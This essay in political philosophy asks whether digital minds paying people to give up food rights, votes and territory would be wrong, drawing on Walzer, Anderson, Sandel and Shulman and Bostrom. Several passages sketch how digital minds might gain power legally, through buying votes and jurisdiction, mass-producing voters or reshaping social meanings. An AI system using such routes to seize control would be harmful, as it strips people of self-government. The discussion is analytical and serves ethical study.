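# Blocked exchanges and the commodification objection to buying out human entitlements

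## What a buyout of human entitlements would be

A buyout of human entitlements is a payment, in money or something else of value, that people accept for permanently giving up a claim that others must respect. The claim might be a right to food, a vote, or a right to keep living in a particular place. In a small and familiar version, a tenant with a protected lease accepts a lump sum from the landlord to move out. Most democracies forbid other buyouts, such as the sale of a vote. The political theorist Michael Walzer calls such a forbidden trade a blocked exchange, because the society that forbids it holds that money should not buy the good.

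Buyouts of human entitlements could become much larger if digital minds come to exist, meaning computer systems with interests that matter morally for their own sake. Some of these minds could get far more out of a given amount of land, water or energy than people do, and they might pay people very large sums to give up their claims to it. The people who sold would be rich, the digital minds would flourish, and nobody would have forced anybody. It is not obvious what would be wrong with that, or whether the answer is the same for food, votes and territory. Philosophers who write about the limits of markets have mostly had human buyers in mind, so we have to infer how their arguments apply to digital ones.

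### Digital minds and super-beneficiaries

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. It replaces a more pejorative term, "utility monster", which Robert Nozick introduced in 1974 for a creature that gains so much more from any sacrifice than others lose by it that utilitarianism seems to require everyone to make those sacrifices. Shulman and Bostrom also define a "super-patient", a being with higher moral status than a human, whose interests would count for more even if they were no stronger. This idea is more controversial, and a buyout does not depend on it.

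Shulman and Bostrom list nine routes by which a digital mind could get superhuman welfare from a unit of resources. The simplest is a lower cost of living. A digital mind needs no house and catches no diseases, and they expect its hardware to become much cheaper than the upkeep of a human brain and body. To illustrate, they suppose that the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which would be 120 months of life instead of one.

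Digital minds could also gain more from resources by running faster. Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that humanlike digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than people, given enough hardware. Such a mind could live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. At low speeds, doubling its hardware would nearly double the life it lived. It would therefore have a reason to keep wanting resources long after a human, who has no comparable way to turn money into more life, would have enough.

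Digital minds could also reproduce much faster than humans, because anyone with spare hardware can copy software. Their population could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population does in centuries. Even if each copy enjoyed only an ordinary life, their combined claims would grow with their number.

The same growth could leave digital buyers poor. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if people or firms keep making digital minds until wages only just cover the cost of running them, wages could fall too low for a human to live on. These minds would have strong moral claims and almost no money. The definition of a super-beneficiary doesn't require it to be wealthy. A buyout needs a buyer who gains more than the seller loses and can also pay, and in an economy full of digital minds the money might belong to their owners instead.

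Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies for dividing resources between humans and super-beneficiaries. Policy A gives everything to humans, policy B gives everything to super-beneficiaries, and policy C gives 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. Someone who cares only about total well-being should find C about 99.99% as good as B. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that C may also be more than 90% as desirable as A from an ordinary human point of view, because digital minds could make the world richer by many orders of magnitude. If total wealth grew a millionfold, 0.01% of it would be a hundred times today's total.

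The 90% figure is a judgment rather than a derivation. It depends on growth of that size and on people caring much more about how much they have than about who is in charge. Shulman and Bostrom regard the division as the easy part and say the greater challenge is an arrangement that stably keeps one side from trampling the other afterwards. They also compare end states, which leaves open how a world in which humans hold nearly everything would become one in which they hold a ten-thousandth. A buyout is one possible route, and it is attractive because everyone who gives something up agrees to it. But it could leave humans with only money in a world that others run, without the protected share they have under policy C.

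Experts do not yet agree that anyone exists who could make the offer. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) says that digital minds "remain, for now, largely hypothetical". Assessments of current language models depend heavily on the assessor's theory. In *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), one optimistic reading of the evidence gives a probability of consciousness of 0.793 or 0.099, depending only on which levels of description the assessor thinks matter. For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts, whose median estimate of the chance of a computer system with subjective experience was 20% by 2030 and 50% by 2050. The experts were also asked to assume that the first such system arrives by 2040 and to estimate what share of all digital welfare would belong to super-beneficiaries ten years later. The survey defined these as individuals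 with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare, a much narrower class than Shulman and Bostrom's efficient users of resources. The median answer was 7.5% and the most common was 0%. Yet the median expert expected digital minds to match the collective welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first one's arrival, though a minority expected far slower growth. So the experts doubted that giant individual minds would matter soon, but most expected that large populations would. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who already think digital minds likely or important.

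### Gift, sale and forced transfer

A farmer can lose a field in three ways. She can give it to her niece, which is a gift. She can sell it to a neighbour, for cash or for two tractors. Or the state can take it for a railway without her consent and pay her what it is worth, which is a forced transfer with compensation. A buyout is a sale in which the holder gives up the entitlement permanently, so leasing the field for ten years is not a buyout, and neither is selling a vote in a single election. Because the holder's refusal is not enough to stop a forced transfer, the taker needs a justification other than consent, however much it pays.

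An entitlement is inalienable if its holder cannot transfer it, either as a gift or for payment. Inalienability does not by itself stop a government from taking the entitlement away. For example, some countries take away prisoners' right to vote, even though prisoners could never have sold it.

### Four things an objector might object to

People who say that votes should not be for sale can mean quite different things. Agmon (2024), in *The moral limits of what, exactly?*, complains that writers on the moral limits of markets treat "markets", "buying and selling" and "putting a price tag" on something as one phenomenon. He distinguishes four targets of objection.

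*Alienation* is the transfer of a good from one person to another on any terms. Someone who objects to the alienation of votes objects even when a citizen gives her vote to a friend for free. Payment may make the transfer worse, but the objection is mainly to the transfer itself.

*Commodification* is buying and selling, that is, exchanging a good for something else. Someone who objects only to this can accept the good being given away. Many people, for example, admire someone who donates a kidney but would forbid that person to sell it. According to Agmon, the usual objection is that buying and selling makes people value the good, or one another, in a worse way.

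*Marketization* is trade within a market, a large set of institutions with competition and prices that follow supply and demand. Agmon shows that commodification can happen without marketization. If a government bought kidneys at a fixed price and allocated them by medical need, also at a fixed price, kidneys would be commodities, but no market would set their price or determine who gets them. Someone mainly worried that rich buyers exploit poor sellers in a kidney market might accept this scheme, while someone who thinks a kidney is not the sort of thing to pay for would still object.

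*Privatization* is the transfer of a public good or service to private hands. People who oppose private prisons because they believe only the public can rightly punish would also object to a prison run by a charity, since their objection does not depend on profit or prices.

The taxonomy matters for buyouts because a digital buyer might have better things to offer than money. The LessWrong post *Beyond control: the strategic case for AI rights* gives the example of an AI that trades a cancer cure for computing power. Suppose a digital mind offered someone fifty more years of healthy life for her vote. On Agmon's definition, this would be commodification even though no money changed hands, because the vote would have become an object of exchange. He sees no significant difference, on the face of it, between paying for a kidney with cash and paying with a flat.

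He does leave room to distinguish money, which measures a good on the same scale as everything else it buys, from barter, which measures the good only against the thing received. A critic who objects only to that common scale could therefore think somewhat better of the life-extension deal. I doubt many critics are so narrow, and barter has its own drawback, since a dying person may find fifty years of life much harder to refuse than cash.

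### The valley

In a hypothetical valley, 10,000 residents live on local food, water and energy. By Shulman and Bostrom's illustrative ratio of 120 digital minds to one human, the energy that sustains the residents could sustain 1.2 million digital minds. A community of digital minds makes every resident three separate offers of $10 million each, and a resident may accept any of them or none.

The first offer is to buy the resident's permanent claim to local food, water and energy. A resident who accepts can still buy food with the money, but can no longer insist on a share if prices soar or supplies run short.

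The second is for the vote, which is part of political standing. Someone with political standing belongs to a political community, can vote in it and is eligible for office.

The third is for the land and jurisdiction over it, meaning the right to make and enforce law there. The offer combines the two, though they are separate. A resident may own a field outright, but jurisdiction belongs to the residents together, if it belongs to them at all, so it is unclear what one resident could sign away.

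If everyone accepted every offer, the buyout would cost $300 billion, or $250,000 for each digital mind that the valley could then sustain. These minds need only be cheap to run and about as happy as people are, so the surveyed experts' doubts about individuals with 1,000 times human welfare do not count against the case.

The case assumes some law that does not exist. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) notes that current law generally treats AI systems as tools, products or services, not as persons who can own or transfer assets. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets out a case for letting digital people hold property and make contracts, on the grounds that such rights could prevent massive harms and injustices. It also warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. The valley's second and third offers show how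 that might happen legally.

The second offer also assumes that the digital minds cannot already vote in the valley. With one vote each, 1.2 million of them would outnumber the residents 120 to 1 and would not need to buy anything. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, conclude that once it is possible to mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the production of such minds. Only the valley's human residents can vote. Whether that is fair to the digital minds is a separate question, which is pressing if they live there.

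It also matters whether the 1.2 million minds exist yet. If they are copies that the community would make after the sale, no existing mind dies when a resident refuses, and people who think morality concerns only those who exist will see little to regret. If the minds already exist and are running short of energy, they could die because of a refusal, which puts far more pressure on the residents.

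All three offers involve commodification, even if the community offered extra years of life instead of money. They are less clearly cases of marketization, since there is one buyer and one fixed price, but they would quickly become so if rival digital communities began to bid. The third offer may also involve privatization, depending on whether the community that takes over the government is a public body or something more like a company. Anyone who holds that votes are inalienable must object to the second offer even at a price of zero.

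Suppose that 9,999 residents accept all three offers and one refuses. Under a buyout, she keeps her claims, and the community has to plan around them. If the authorities instead took her claims and paid her the same $30 million as her neighbours, that would be a forced transfer with compensation.

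## Walzer: goods that money may not buy

If all 10,000 residents of the valley sold willingly, each would end up with $30 million, and an objector would have to explain what was wrong with a trade that made everyone richer. Michael Walzer's *Spheres of Justice* (1983) suggests that the digital community would be using its wealth to get things that no one should get just because they are wealthy. Walzer was not writing about digital minds, so we have to infer what his argument implies for the valley.

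### Social meanings and dominance

Walzer begins by arguing that goods get their value from their social meaning, a rough common understanding of what each good is for. People form this understanding as they create goods together. Bread can be the staff of life, the body of Christ or the symbol of the Sabbath. If the gods demanded that people burn their bread, Walzer says, it would be far from clear that eating was its primary use. Because meanings vary so much between societies, he doubts that any one list of basic goods holds everywhere.

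The meaning of a good then determines how people should distribute it. A society that understands medicine as a remedy for illness should give it to the sick. Love is the right reason to marry someone, but, as Reiner (2025) notes in *Walzer and Justice*, giving someone a public office out of love is nepotism. Walzer uses the term "sphere" for an area of life with its own goods and its own rule for distributing them.

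Walzer tolerates a good deal of inequality inside each sphere, such as one person owning a yacht when another doesn't. He objects to dominance, in which people who hold one good can use it to command many others. To prevent it, he proposes that nobody should receive a good x merely because they have some other good y, without regard to what x means. A society that follows this rule throughout has what he calls complex equality. Some of its members are richer than others, and some have more honour or power, but nobody can turn an advantage in one sphere into an advantage in all of them.

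Walzer rejects what he calls simple equality, in which everyone has the same amount of money. Arneson (1990) reconstructs his reasons in *Against "Complex Equality"*. People would soon trade their way back to inequality, so the state would have to keep redistributing, and a state strong enough to do that would attract everyone who wanted a monopoly of political power. Walzer would rather leave money unequal and limit what it buys.

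Money needs such limits more than most goods do, because people hold it to get other things. In *Money and commodities*, the fourth chapter of the book, Walzer borrows Marx's phrase for money, "the universal pander". Money brings people and goods together across every moral barrier, and blocked exchanges are meant to prevent this.

In the valley, y is the digital community's wealth, and with its three offers the community is trying to turn that wealth into food security, votes and government. Walzer would not object to the community's being rich. His rule also applies when a digital mind offers fifty years of healthy life for a vote, and this trade breaks the rule twice: the digital mind gets the vote because it has a cure, and the resident gets the cure because she has a vote. A neighbour's child who is just as ill, but too young to vote, gets nothing. Walzer would therefore consider this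 barter worse than buying the vote with cash, because it also distributes medicine for a reason other than illness.

### The list

Walzer's fourth chapter lists fourteen kinds of exchange that he believed the United States blocked at the time. Most get only a few sentences. *Spheres of Justice #6* (2019), a blogger's summary of the chapter, calls the writing sometimes too sketchy but says this is hard to avoid in a broad survey of so many times and places.

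Several entries protect persons and their basic liberties. Nobody may buy or sell human beings, and for Walzer this means that people may not sell themselves into slavery. Nobody has to pay for freedom of speech or religion, for the right to marry and have children, or for permission to leave the country. Nobody may buy a criminal verdict.

Two more entries concern public power. Citizens may not sell their votes, and officials may not sell their decisions. People also may not buy political offices, a practice Walzer compares to simony, the sale of positions in the church. The public depends on the work of office-holders, and wealth does not show that someone can do that work. Another entry bars people from buying exemptions from duties that the community imposes, such as military service and jury duty.

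Basic welfare and what Walzer calls desperate exchanges both involve a minimum standard. Everyone should get a minimum of basic welfare without paying, but people may buy more. The police, for example, should protect a shopkeeper without charging her, though she may also hire a night watchman. A desperate exchange is a trade that a person accepts because she has no decent alternative. Walzer's examples of how societies block such trades are labour laws such as the minimum wage and the eight-hour day. These laws limit how far workers can underbid one another. He admits that people will always dispute what counts as desperate.

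The rest of the list consists of prizes and honours, divine grace, love and friendship, and a long series of crimes, such as murder for hire. Love and friendship hardly need a law to protect them from buyers, because someone who pays for a friend gets only company. But a bought vote counts as much as any other, so the law has to prevent vote buying.

Walzer's list clearly covers the offer for votes, but it is less clear whether it covers the offer for food, water and energy. Under the entry on basic welfare, nobody should have to pay for the minimum, but this doesn't settle whether someone who already has it may give up the guarantee for cash. The ban on desperate exchanges would cover a starving resident, but it might not cover a well-fed one choosing between her present life and $10 million.

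Walzer's underlying argument supports a firmer answer than his list does. If a community guarantees food because its members need it, the guarantee should follow need, and people still need to eat after they are paid. But digital minds also need energy. If they are members of the community, and 120 of them would shut down without the energy that sustains one resident, distribution by need might give them a large share of that energy without any payment. Walzer's theory rules out wealth as the reason for moving the energy, but it does not guarantee that the humans keep it.

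Walzer's list of blocked exchanges does not include territory. He discusses it in his second chapter, on membership, where he asks who may enter and settle in a country rather than whether a people may sell its territory and leave. He allows a community to control admission, within limits. He argues that under the "White Australia" policy, which kept a large continent with a small population for white settlers, Australians facing needy outsiders would have had to give up either the racial rule or some of the land. Again, the outsiders' claim rests on need, not on what they could pay. As for the valley's third offer, an owner may sell a field because it is an ordinary commodity, but jurisdiction is a form of political power, so the ban on buying political power covers it.

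### Exemption for $300

Walzer's main historical example of a blocked exchange is buying exemption from military service, which was once legal in the United States. In March 1863, during the Civil War, Congress passed a conscription act that let a drafted man pay $300 to avoid service or hire a substitute to go in his place. Newspapers ran the headline "Three Hundred Dollars or Your Life", and in July riots against the draft killed more than a hundred people. Congress largely abolished the fee the following year, though men in the North could still hire substitutes until the war ended.

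Walzer thought the fee was wrong because the state could not impose a dangerous duty on its citizens and then excuse some of them for a price. The duty came with citizenship, whether or not a citizen had $300. His objection doesn't depend on the fee being too high for the poor. Some cities and counties subsidized it for men they drafted, and insurance societies sold policies to cover it for a monthly premium, so that many ordinary workers could have afforded it. On Walzer's view, the exemption still should not have been for sale.

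The public hated the fee more than it hated substitution, and Agmon's distinction between commodification and marketization may help explain why. The government set and collected the fee at a fixed price, while substitutes sold their service in something like a market, with competing buyers and a price that could change. The anger may therefore have come from seeing the government itself put a price on a citizen's life, and was probably not directed at market pricing as such.

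The case is weaker as evidence of a settled American understanding of citizenship. *The Economics of US Civil War* notes that states allowed substitution in the militia drafts of the Revolutionary War, and that later American drafts dropped both substitution and the fee. So Americans had long accepted that a man could pay another to serve for him, and they later changed their minds. The riots of 1863 are also poor evidence, because many of the rioters in New York attacked and killed Black residents, and those attacks can hardly be read as an interpretation of citizenship. Walzer credits the resistance with drawing the line between what was and was not for sale. But he also thinks the objection would have been sound even if a majority had rejected it, because a majority can misunderstand the logic of its own institutions, and on that view the injustice of the fee did not depend on the rioters.

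A draftee paid to escape a burden, whereas a resident of the valley would receive payment for giving up a power. The two cases are more alike than they seem if voting is partly a duty, since the seller takes $10 million and leaves the work of self-government to whoever remains. When a man bought his exemption in 1863, the army still needed soldiers, so somebody else faced the danger. Similarly, if 9,999 residents sell their votes, the one who refuses gets no money and loses every fellow citizen with whom she could have formed a majority.

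### A town with one owner

George Pullman, who manufactured railway sleeping cars, built a town for his workers in Illinois at the start of the 1880s. A land association bought the ground and built the houses and other buildings, and Pullman initially held about 95% of its shares. *Pullman*, a social study from less than four years after the founding, puts the population at eight thousand and describes the place as "social experimentation on a vast scale". The tenants had come by choice and could leave, but while they stayed, their employer was also their landlord and, in practice, their government.

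Walzer argues that Pullman could own the town's buildings, but that owning them gave him no right to rule the people who lived there, however well he ran the town. In his view, authority over people has to come from those people as citizens, and a landlord who claims it turns property into political power. In 1894 President Cleveland sent 12,000 federal troops to suppress a strike in the town, and some years later the Illinois Supreme Court made the company give the town up.

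Walzer extends the court's argument by asking why, if owning a town did not entitle Pullman to rule it, owning a factory should. He concludes that workers in large firms should share in governing them. A common reply is that people can refuse a contract with a firm, while a government can coerce them. But Pullman's tenants had also signed contracts, and anyone who thinks those contracts did not settle who should govern the town needs some other difference between a town and a factory.

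A digital community that bought every field in the valley would stand in the same position toward the last human resident as Pullman did toward the residents of his town. It would own everything around her, but on Walzer's argument it would have no more right to govern her than it had before the sale. Her neighbours could not give it that right by selling their land, because they could sell only what was theirs.

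Suppose instead that every human left and 1.2 million digital minds moved in. The digital minds could then claim to govern the valley because they lived there, which is the same reason Walzer would have let Pullman's tenants govern their town. The purchase would explain how they came to be there, but their authority would not rest on it. If the buyer were a firm that owned the digital minds and ran them in the valley, it would have much more control over its residents than Pullman had over his, since they could not move out. Those residents, rather than the departing humans, would have the strongest complaint.

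### Whether being for sale is the problem

In *Money and Complex Equality*, Waldron (1995) argues that Walzer misdescribes how money affects social meanings, and that classifying goods mainly by whether people can exchange them for money is a mistake. He thinks some payments are wrong for other reasons, and that people should question the meanings of goods instead of taking them as given.

The example of a bribed judge suggests that money can be incidental to what makes an exchange wrong. Her verdict is just as corrupt if the bribe is a cow or a favour to her son, because in each case she has decided for a reason other than the evidence. Walzer's treatment of police protection points the same way. People may buy extra protection, but basic protection must not depend on payment, so calling protection simply "for sale" or "not for sale" misses what matters about it.

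This criticism weakens Walzer's list of blocked exchanges more than his rule about x and y. The rule is not specific to money, and he also applies it to officials who use political power to get the best consumer goods. But if Waldron is right, listing votes or food as unsaleable explains very little. One would have to know what each claim does for its holder and whether selling it would defeat that purpose.

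The list also misses less direct ways of turning money into political influence. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin pointed out in The New York Review of Books in 1983 that money influences politics mainly by buying television time, not votes. Even if the valley's second offer were banned, the digital community could leave every vote in human hands and spend a fraction of its $300 billion on campaigns.

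Digital minds might not even need to convert their wealth. Arneson objects that complex equality allows the same people to come out far ahead in every sphere, so long as they succeed in each for the appropriate reason. Walzer's answer, which Reiner defends, is a "democratic wager" that human talents are too varied for this to happen. Someone with a gift for business may have no gift for friendship or public office. The wager is reasonable for humans but much less so for minds that may think thousands of times faster and might be better qualified for most offices as well as better at business. Such minds could come to hold every important position in the valley without buying anything, and nobody would have grounds for complaint under Walzer's rule.

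Arneson also separates the dominance of a good from the domination of people. On his definition, one person dominates another by having a great deal of control over her life, which she does not have over his, and using it in ways she has good reason to find onerous or degrading. Either can occur without much of the other. A digital community might buy all the votes in the valley and then leave the residents in peace with their $10 million each. Money would be dominant, but there would be little domination, at least while the community's restraint lasted. A digital majority that won power in a fair election could also make the residents miserable. Many people who object to a buyout probably fear that misery, and keeping money out of politics would protect them from only one of its causes.

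### Whose meanings count

Dworkin mainly objected that Americans do not share the understandings Walzer relies on. Even people who agree that everyone should have some medical care disagree about whether that includes a heart transplant. Agreement can also be a problem for Walzer's view. Arneson cites the sociologist Andrew Walder's work on Chinese factories, where party officials handed out scarce consumer goods to politically loyal workers. Walder's informants reported that employees did not generally think this illegitimate. If shared meanings settle what is just, it is hard to see how Walzer could object to the arrangement.

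In his published reply, Walzer denied that his method leaves a critic with nothing to say. He argued that critics usually appeal to principles people already hold and complain that the powerful do not live up to them. He compared this to Dworkin's own account of how a good judge decides a hard case by looking for the principles behind existing law. Walzer accepted that interpretations will differ, but he held that some are deeper than others and that an argument about what a good means shows that people have a common tradition to argue about.

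Dworkin answered with the mixed American record on medicine. The country provided some public care for those most in need, but the rich had always bought better care. One could read this record as a commitment to the market with a few lapses, a commitment to need with more lapses, or a principled compromise. A critic needs a standard to choose among these readings. Dworkin argued that if the standard is justice, then justice does not come from convention, and that without some such standard political theory "will be only a mirror". Dworkin seems to have the stronger argument on a question as divided as medicine. Walzer's method works better where law and opinion clearly agree, as they do on the sale of votes.

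Reiner's reassessment gives Walzer a stronger reply on medicine. On Reiner's reading, the relevant shared understanding is a modern commitment to long life and relief from suffering. Few people today would choose the short and glorious life of Achilles over a long and obscure one. Walzer infers from this commitment that medical care should be free, so he could defend free care during the Reagan years, when voters kept electing a government that promised to cut welfare spending. This reading leaves much room to criticize existing practice. It also shifts the dispute to whether Walzer's inference is sound, because a person can value a long life and still think that insurance companies should sell the means to it. Residents of the valley could likewise share a deep commitment to running their own lives and disagree about whether that includes the freedom to sell a vote.

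The disagreement could go deeper with digital minds. The residents know energy as heat, light and a monthly bill. A digital mind needs energy as people need food, and if it can run faster, more energy also gives it extra life. A mind with backup copies may not fear death as people do, so it may lack the commitment from which Walzer derives the meaning of medicine. A mind that can make a thousand copies of itself in a weekend may find it odd to distribute political power by counting individuals.

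Whether these understandings count depends first on whether the digital minds are members of the community. Walzer discusses the resident foreigners of ancient Athens and the guest workers of modern Europe, and argues that a democracy may not keep a permanent class of people who live and work under its laws without a path to citizenship. If digital minds have morally important interests and live and work in the valley permanently, the same argument seems to apply to them. The assumed rule that only humans vote there would then be unjust by Walzer's standards, and the digital minds would have a say in what food, votes and territory mean.

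New minds' say over a community's social meanings could become overwhelming. Bostrom and Shulman worry that someone could mass-produce minds to win elections, and the same method would work on social meanings. A community that wanted votes to be saleable could make a million copies of a mind that already thought they were. Walzer's remark that majorities can misread their own institutions offers some protection, since a million new opinions do not instantly change the logic of an old constitution. That protection probably wouldn't last, because the new members would pass laws and build institutions of their own. After a few decades, an honest interpreter might find that votes there had become something one could sell.

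Walzer has a proposal for societies whose members come from radically different traditions. He told Dworkin that politics must sometimes substitute for justice, and that the groups may have to negotiate an accommodation in which different rules apply to different people. The valley could adopt one rule for human medicine and another for the repair of digital minds. Energy is harder, because both groups want the same supply and understand it differently. Reiner grants that recent migration is already a stark test of the theory, since groups within one country may not share the meanings to which Walzer appeals. Migrants and their hosts at least share a need for food, which digital minds lack. Dworkin would add that a person can belong to more than one tradition, and that people who share an abstract principle often disagree about how to apply it. Digital minds that had learned to think from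 human writing might well agree with the valley's residents that everyone deserves a fair share, but disagree with them about what almost everyone's fair share is.

Human meanings can justify blocking a sale without binding the buyers, even if the digital minds live elsewhere and are not members. A country can forbid its citizens to sell their votes even if a foreign billionaire rejects its idea of what a vote is, because the law binds the seller. The residents could refuse the second and third offers on these grounds, whatever the buyers thought.

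The outsiders could still demand a justification for going without energy, and telling a mind about to shut down that energy means something else in the valley would be a poor one. Walzer accepts that communities owe some help to strangers in urgent need, and in *Thick and Thin* (1994) he describes a minimal morality that holds across cultures. Neither this duty nor the minimal morality gives an outsider a right to buy a vote, but the duty might oblige the residents to send some of their energy to minds that would otherwise stop running.

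## Anderson and Sandel: payment as the wrong way to value a good

Walzer's case against selling votes depends on what a particular society takes a vote to be, so it could weaken if people came to see votes differently. Elizabeth Anderson and Michael Sandel, who also want to limit markets, try to avoid relying on a society's current views. They argue that some ways of valuing a thing are better than others, and that paying for certain things is a bad way to value them, however normal it has become.

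### Different ways of valuing

In *The Ethical Limitations of the Market* (1990), Anderson asked what distinguishes economic goods, which people can properly buy and sell, from other goods. People were then arguing about markets in blood, kidneys and sex. She developed her answer in her book *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993).

Anderson is a pluralist about value. She holds that goods differ in how people should value them as well as in how much. It makes sense to use a hammer, respect a colleague, love a child and stand in awe of a mountain. A parent who said that she valued her child nine thousand times as much as her hammer would have mistaken a difference in kind for a difference in amount. Anderson also holds that people can value some goods only together. A friendship, for example, belongs to both friends, and neither can have a share of it without the other.

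One of Anderson's examples is an ugly bracelet from a friend. It makes sense to cherish the bracelet while the friendship lasts and to stop if the friends become enemies, though the bracelet itself hasn't changed. A jeweller's price, even if correct, wouldn't reflect this difference.

Anderson thinks these ways of valuing depend on institutions. She argues that nobody can honour a person without a social practice in which others recognise certain gestures as honouring. If the practice disappears, so does that way of valuing. She worries about the spread of markets because a society that lets people buy and sell a good may make it impossible for them to value it in other ways.

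In *Making Sense of Value*, a review of the book, Piper (1996) accepts the point about honour but thinks the general claim is much too strong. People sometimes feel gratitude that no words or gesture can adequately express. If valuing something required an accepted way of showing it, it would also be hard to explain how anyone invents a new way. Anderson says that a society without suitable practices should create them, which assumes that its members already hold the relevant values. If Piper is right, people could still value a vote as a share in self-government even if there were a market in votes. The market could make this harder, though, and most of what Anderson says about markets needs only that weaker claim.

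Anderson's pluralism also casts doubt on the arithmetic that makes a buyout attractive. One resident's energy could sustain 120 digital minds, which is decisive for anyone who wants only to maximise total well-being. Anderson denies that it makes sense to maximise the value of goods that have no common measure. She also thinks that most states of the world matter only because it makes sense to care about the people, animals and things in them, so a bigger total is not worth pursuing for its own sake. Qizilbash (2019) notes Sandel's related complaint that many of economists' recommendations rest on utilitarian assumptions. Anderson's view does not entitle the residents to ignore the digital minds. If those minds have interests of their own, it makes sense to care about them directly, and 120 of them about to lose power would deserve the residents' concern before anyone calculated a total.

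### Market norms and political goods

*Anderson's criticism of markets*, a Pomona College course handout, lists five norms that Anderson associates with markets. Buying shoes usually follows all five. The trade is impersonal, since the shopkeeper and the customer need no other relationship. It is egoistic, because each looks after her own interests, and exclusive, because the buyer can stop anyone else from using the shoes. The shop responds to wants, selling to anyone who can pay without asking whether they have a good reason for wanting the shoes. Finally, a customer who dislikes the shoes shops elsewhere instead of discussing with others how to improve them. Anderson uses the economist Albert Hirschman's terms for this, calling it "exit" rather than "voice".

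Anderson accepts the sale of ordinary goods such as shoes, and she thinks the market is the best institution for realising some values. She objects when market norms govern goods that citizens hold in common, such as roads, parks and schools.

Suppose a city sells its roads and parks to companies. The new owners may exclude people who don't pay, so residents can no longer go where they like or meet whom they like without an owner's permission. That is a loss of freedom even if the tolls are low. The owners also respond to whatever paying customers want, whereas citizens who run a park together can ask one another why a football pitch should come before a playground. A resident who dislikes the result can now only take her money to a different park. Anderson thinks citizens who move from voice to exit in this way also lose a fraternal relationship with one another. She is especially concerned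 about schools, which she thinks voice should govern because they train future citizens.

These norms suit a vote even less than they suit a road, because a vote is a form of voice. A resident who sells hers for $10 million leaves the valley's politics but still lives under its laws. The buyer only has to offer her enough money, and doesn't have to give her reasons as a candidate seeking her support normally would. The third offer, $10 million for each resident's portion of the government, has a similar fault because it treats a shared good as 10,000 private ones. Anderson objects in a similar way to contracts that divide a marriage as if it were two bundles of separate goods.

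The digital community might still value votes in a way that Anderson would respect. Its members could want to share in governing a place they depend on, and they might study every ballot more carefully than the residents did. Her objection would then apply to the sellers and the exchange, but hardly to the buyers' reasons for wanting a vote. Those reasons would support giving the digital minds the vote, which would make the purchase unnecessary.

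Anderson regards her limits on markets as liberal. She defines freedom as access to a wide range of significant options for expressing different valuations, and autonomy as "confident self-government". A ban on selling votes takes one option away from each resident, but allowing sales can take an option away too. The resident who refused all three offers wanted to run the valley together with her neighbours, and after 9,999 sales she can't. Whether the ban leaves people freer depends on which option matters more. A resident with debts and no interest in politics could reasonably disagree with Anderson about that.

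Payment also doesn't always bring all five norms with it. According to notes from a Pomona College class, Anderson's norms match economic theory's assumptions about behaviour, and actual trade is often warmer than the theory. A baker may give credit to a family in trouble, and a homeowner may turn down the highest bid because the bidder would demolish the house. Dawson (1997), in *Exit, Voice and Values in Economic Institutions*, asks whether some good relationships grow in economic life and break down in politics. Voice is worth less to people who always lose the vote. In a valley where one faction won every election, the other voters might think they would give up little by selling their votes, and Anderson would have to persuade them that being heard was still worth $10 million.

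### Sandel's two objections

Sandel (1998) opens *What Money Can't Buy*, his Tanner Lectures at Oxford, with a five-pound tip that a wealthy student left for the historian Christopher Hill, then a young tutor. Sandel assumes that Hill saw the tip as an indignity. Sandel then distinguishes two objections to the spread of markets that people often treat as one.

Sandel's fairness objection, which he calls coercion in these lectures, is that need or severe inequality may leave a seller with little real choice. His example is a peasant who sells a kidney or a cornea to feed a starving family. The corruption objection is that buying and selling certain goods degrades them. Someone who thinks the human body is sacred may object to kidney sales for this reason, whatever the seller's circumstances.

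The fairness and corruption objections are independent. If the peasant had a secure income and still wanted to sell his kidney, the fairness objection would no longer apply, because it concerns only his bargaining position. The corruption objection would remain, and it would apply equally to a millionaire. A sale can also be unfair without corrupting anything. If a starving man trades his house for a sack of grain, he has made a terrible bargain, but few people think that houses or grain are too precious to sell.

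The fairness objection always appeals to the ideal of consent, but the corruption objection needs a new argument for each good, because the objector has to explain what the good is for and how payment damages it. Sandel admits two difficulties with this. An explanation based on a society's current beliefs can't be used to criticise that society, which was also Dworkin's complaint about Walzer. If the explanation is instead based on a fixed essence of the practice, many people will deny that there is one. Sandel tries to avoid both difficulties by comparing cases and revising the judgment about each in light of the others. For example, someone who thinks selling babies is wrong and selling sperm is fine may change her mind about one of them after considering paid surrogacy, in which a woman bears a child for a fee and gives it up.

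According to Sandel, all corruption arguments imply that no single unit can measure every good without loss. His example is St Anne's, a women's college at Oxford in the 1970s, where some older members of the faculty opposed overnight male guests on moral grounds. They were embarrassed to say so, and argued instead that the guests would use hot water and wear out mattresses. The reformers agreed to a charge of fifty pence a night, and the next day's headline in the Guardian was "St. Anne's Girls: Fifty Pence a Night". The fee may have covered the hot water, but it did not reflect the older members' moral objection.

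Sandel applies both objections to the modern American army. African Americans made up 30% of the US Army troops sent to the Gulf War, almost three times their share of the population, and children from the richest 15% of families enlisted at a fifth of the national rate. These figures are evidence that some recruits had few alternatives, which a more equal society could correct. But Sandel thinks military service is an obligation of citizenship, and turning it into a paid job corrupts it even if every recruit has good alternatives. If soldiering were just another job, he asks, why should a country hire only its own citizens, or run its own army? Shortly before the lectures, Papua New Guinea had hired a private company for $32 million to put down a rebellion.

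Sandel's treatment of voting is more directly relevant to the valley. He relies on a civic republican idea of citizenship, in which being free means sharing in self-rule, and citizens need certain virtues to do it well, such as concern for the common good. He contrasts this with the view that elections exist to add up people's interests. People who hold that view, he says, will struggle to distinguish taking $500 from a party boss for a vote from voting for a candidate who promises a $500 tax cut. The tax cut comes out of public money, which if anything seems worse. The candidate may break the promise, but a voter could treat a 50% chance of $500 as worth $250. Bribes are secret and go only to some people, but an open market in votes would end the secrecy and let everyone sell. Sandel concludes that if elections only add up interests, there is no good reason to ban vote sales.

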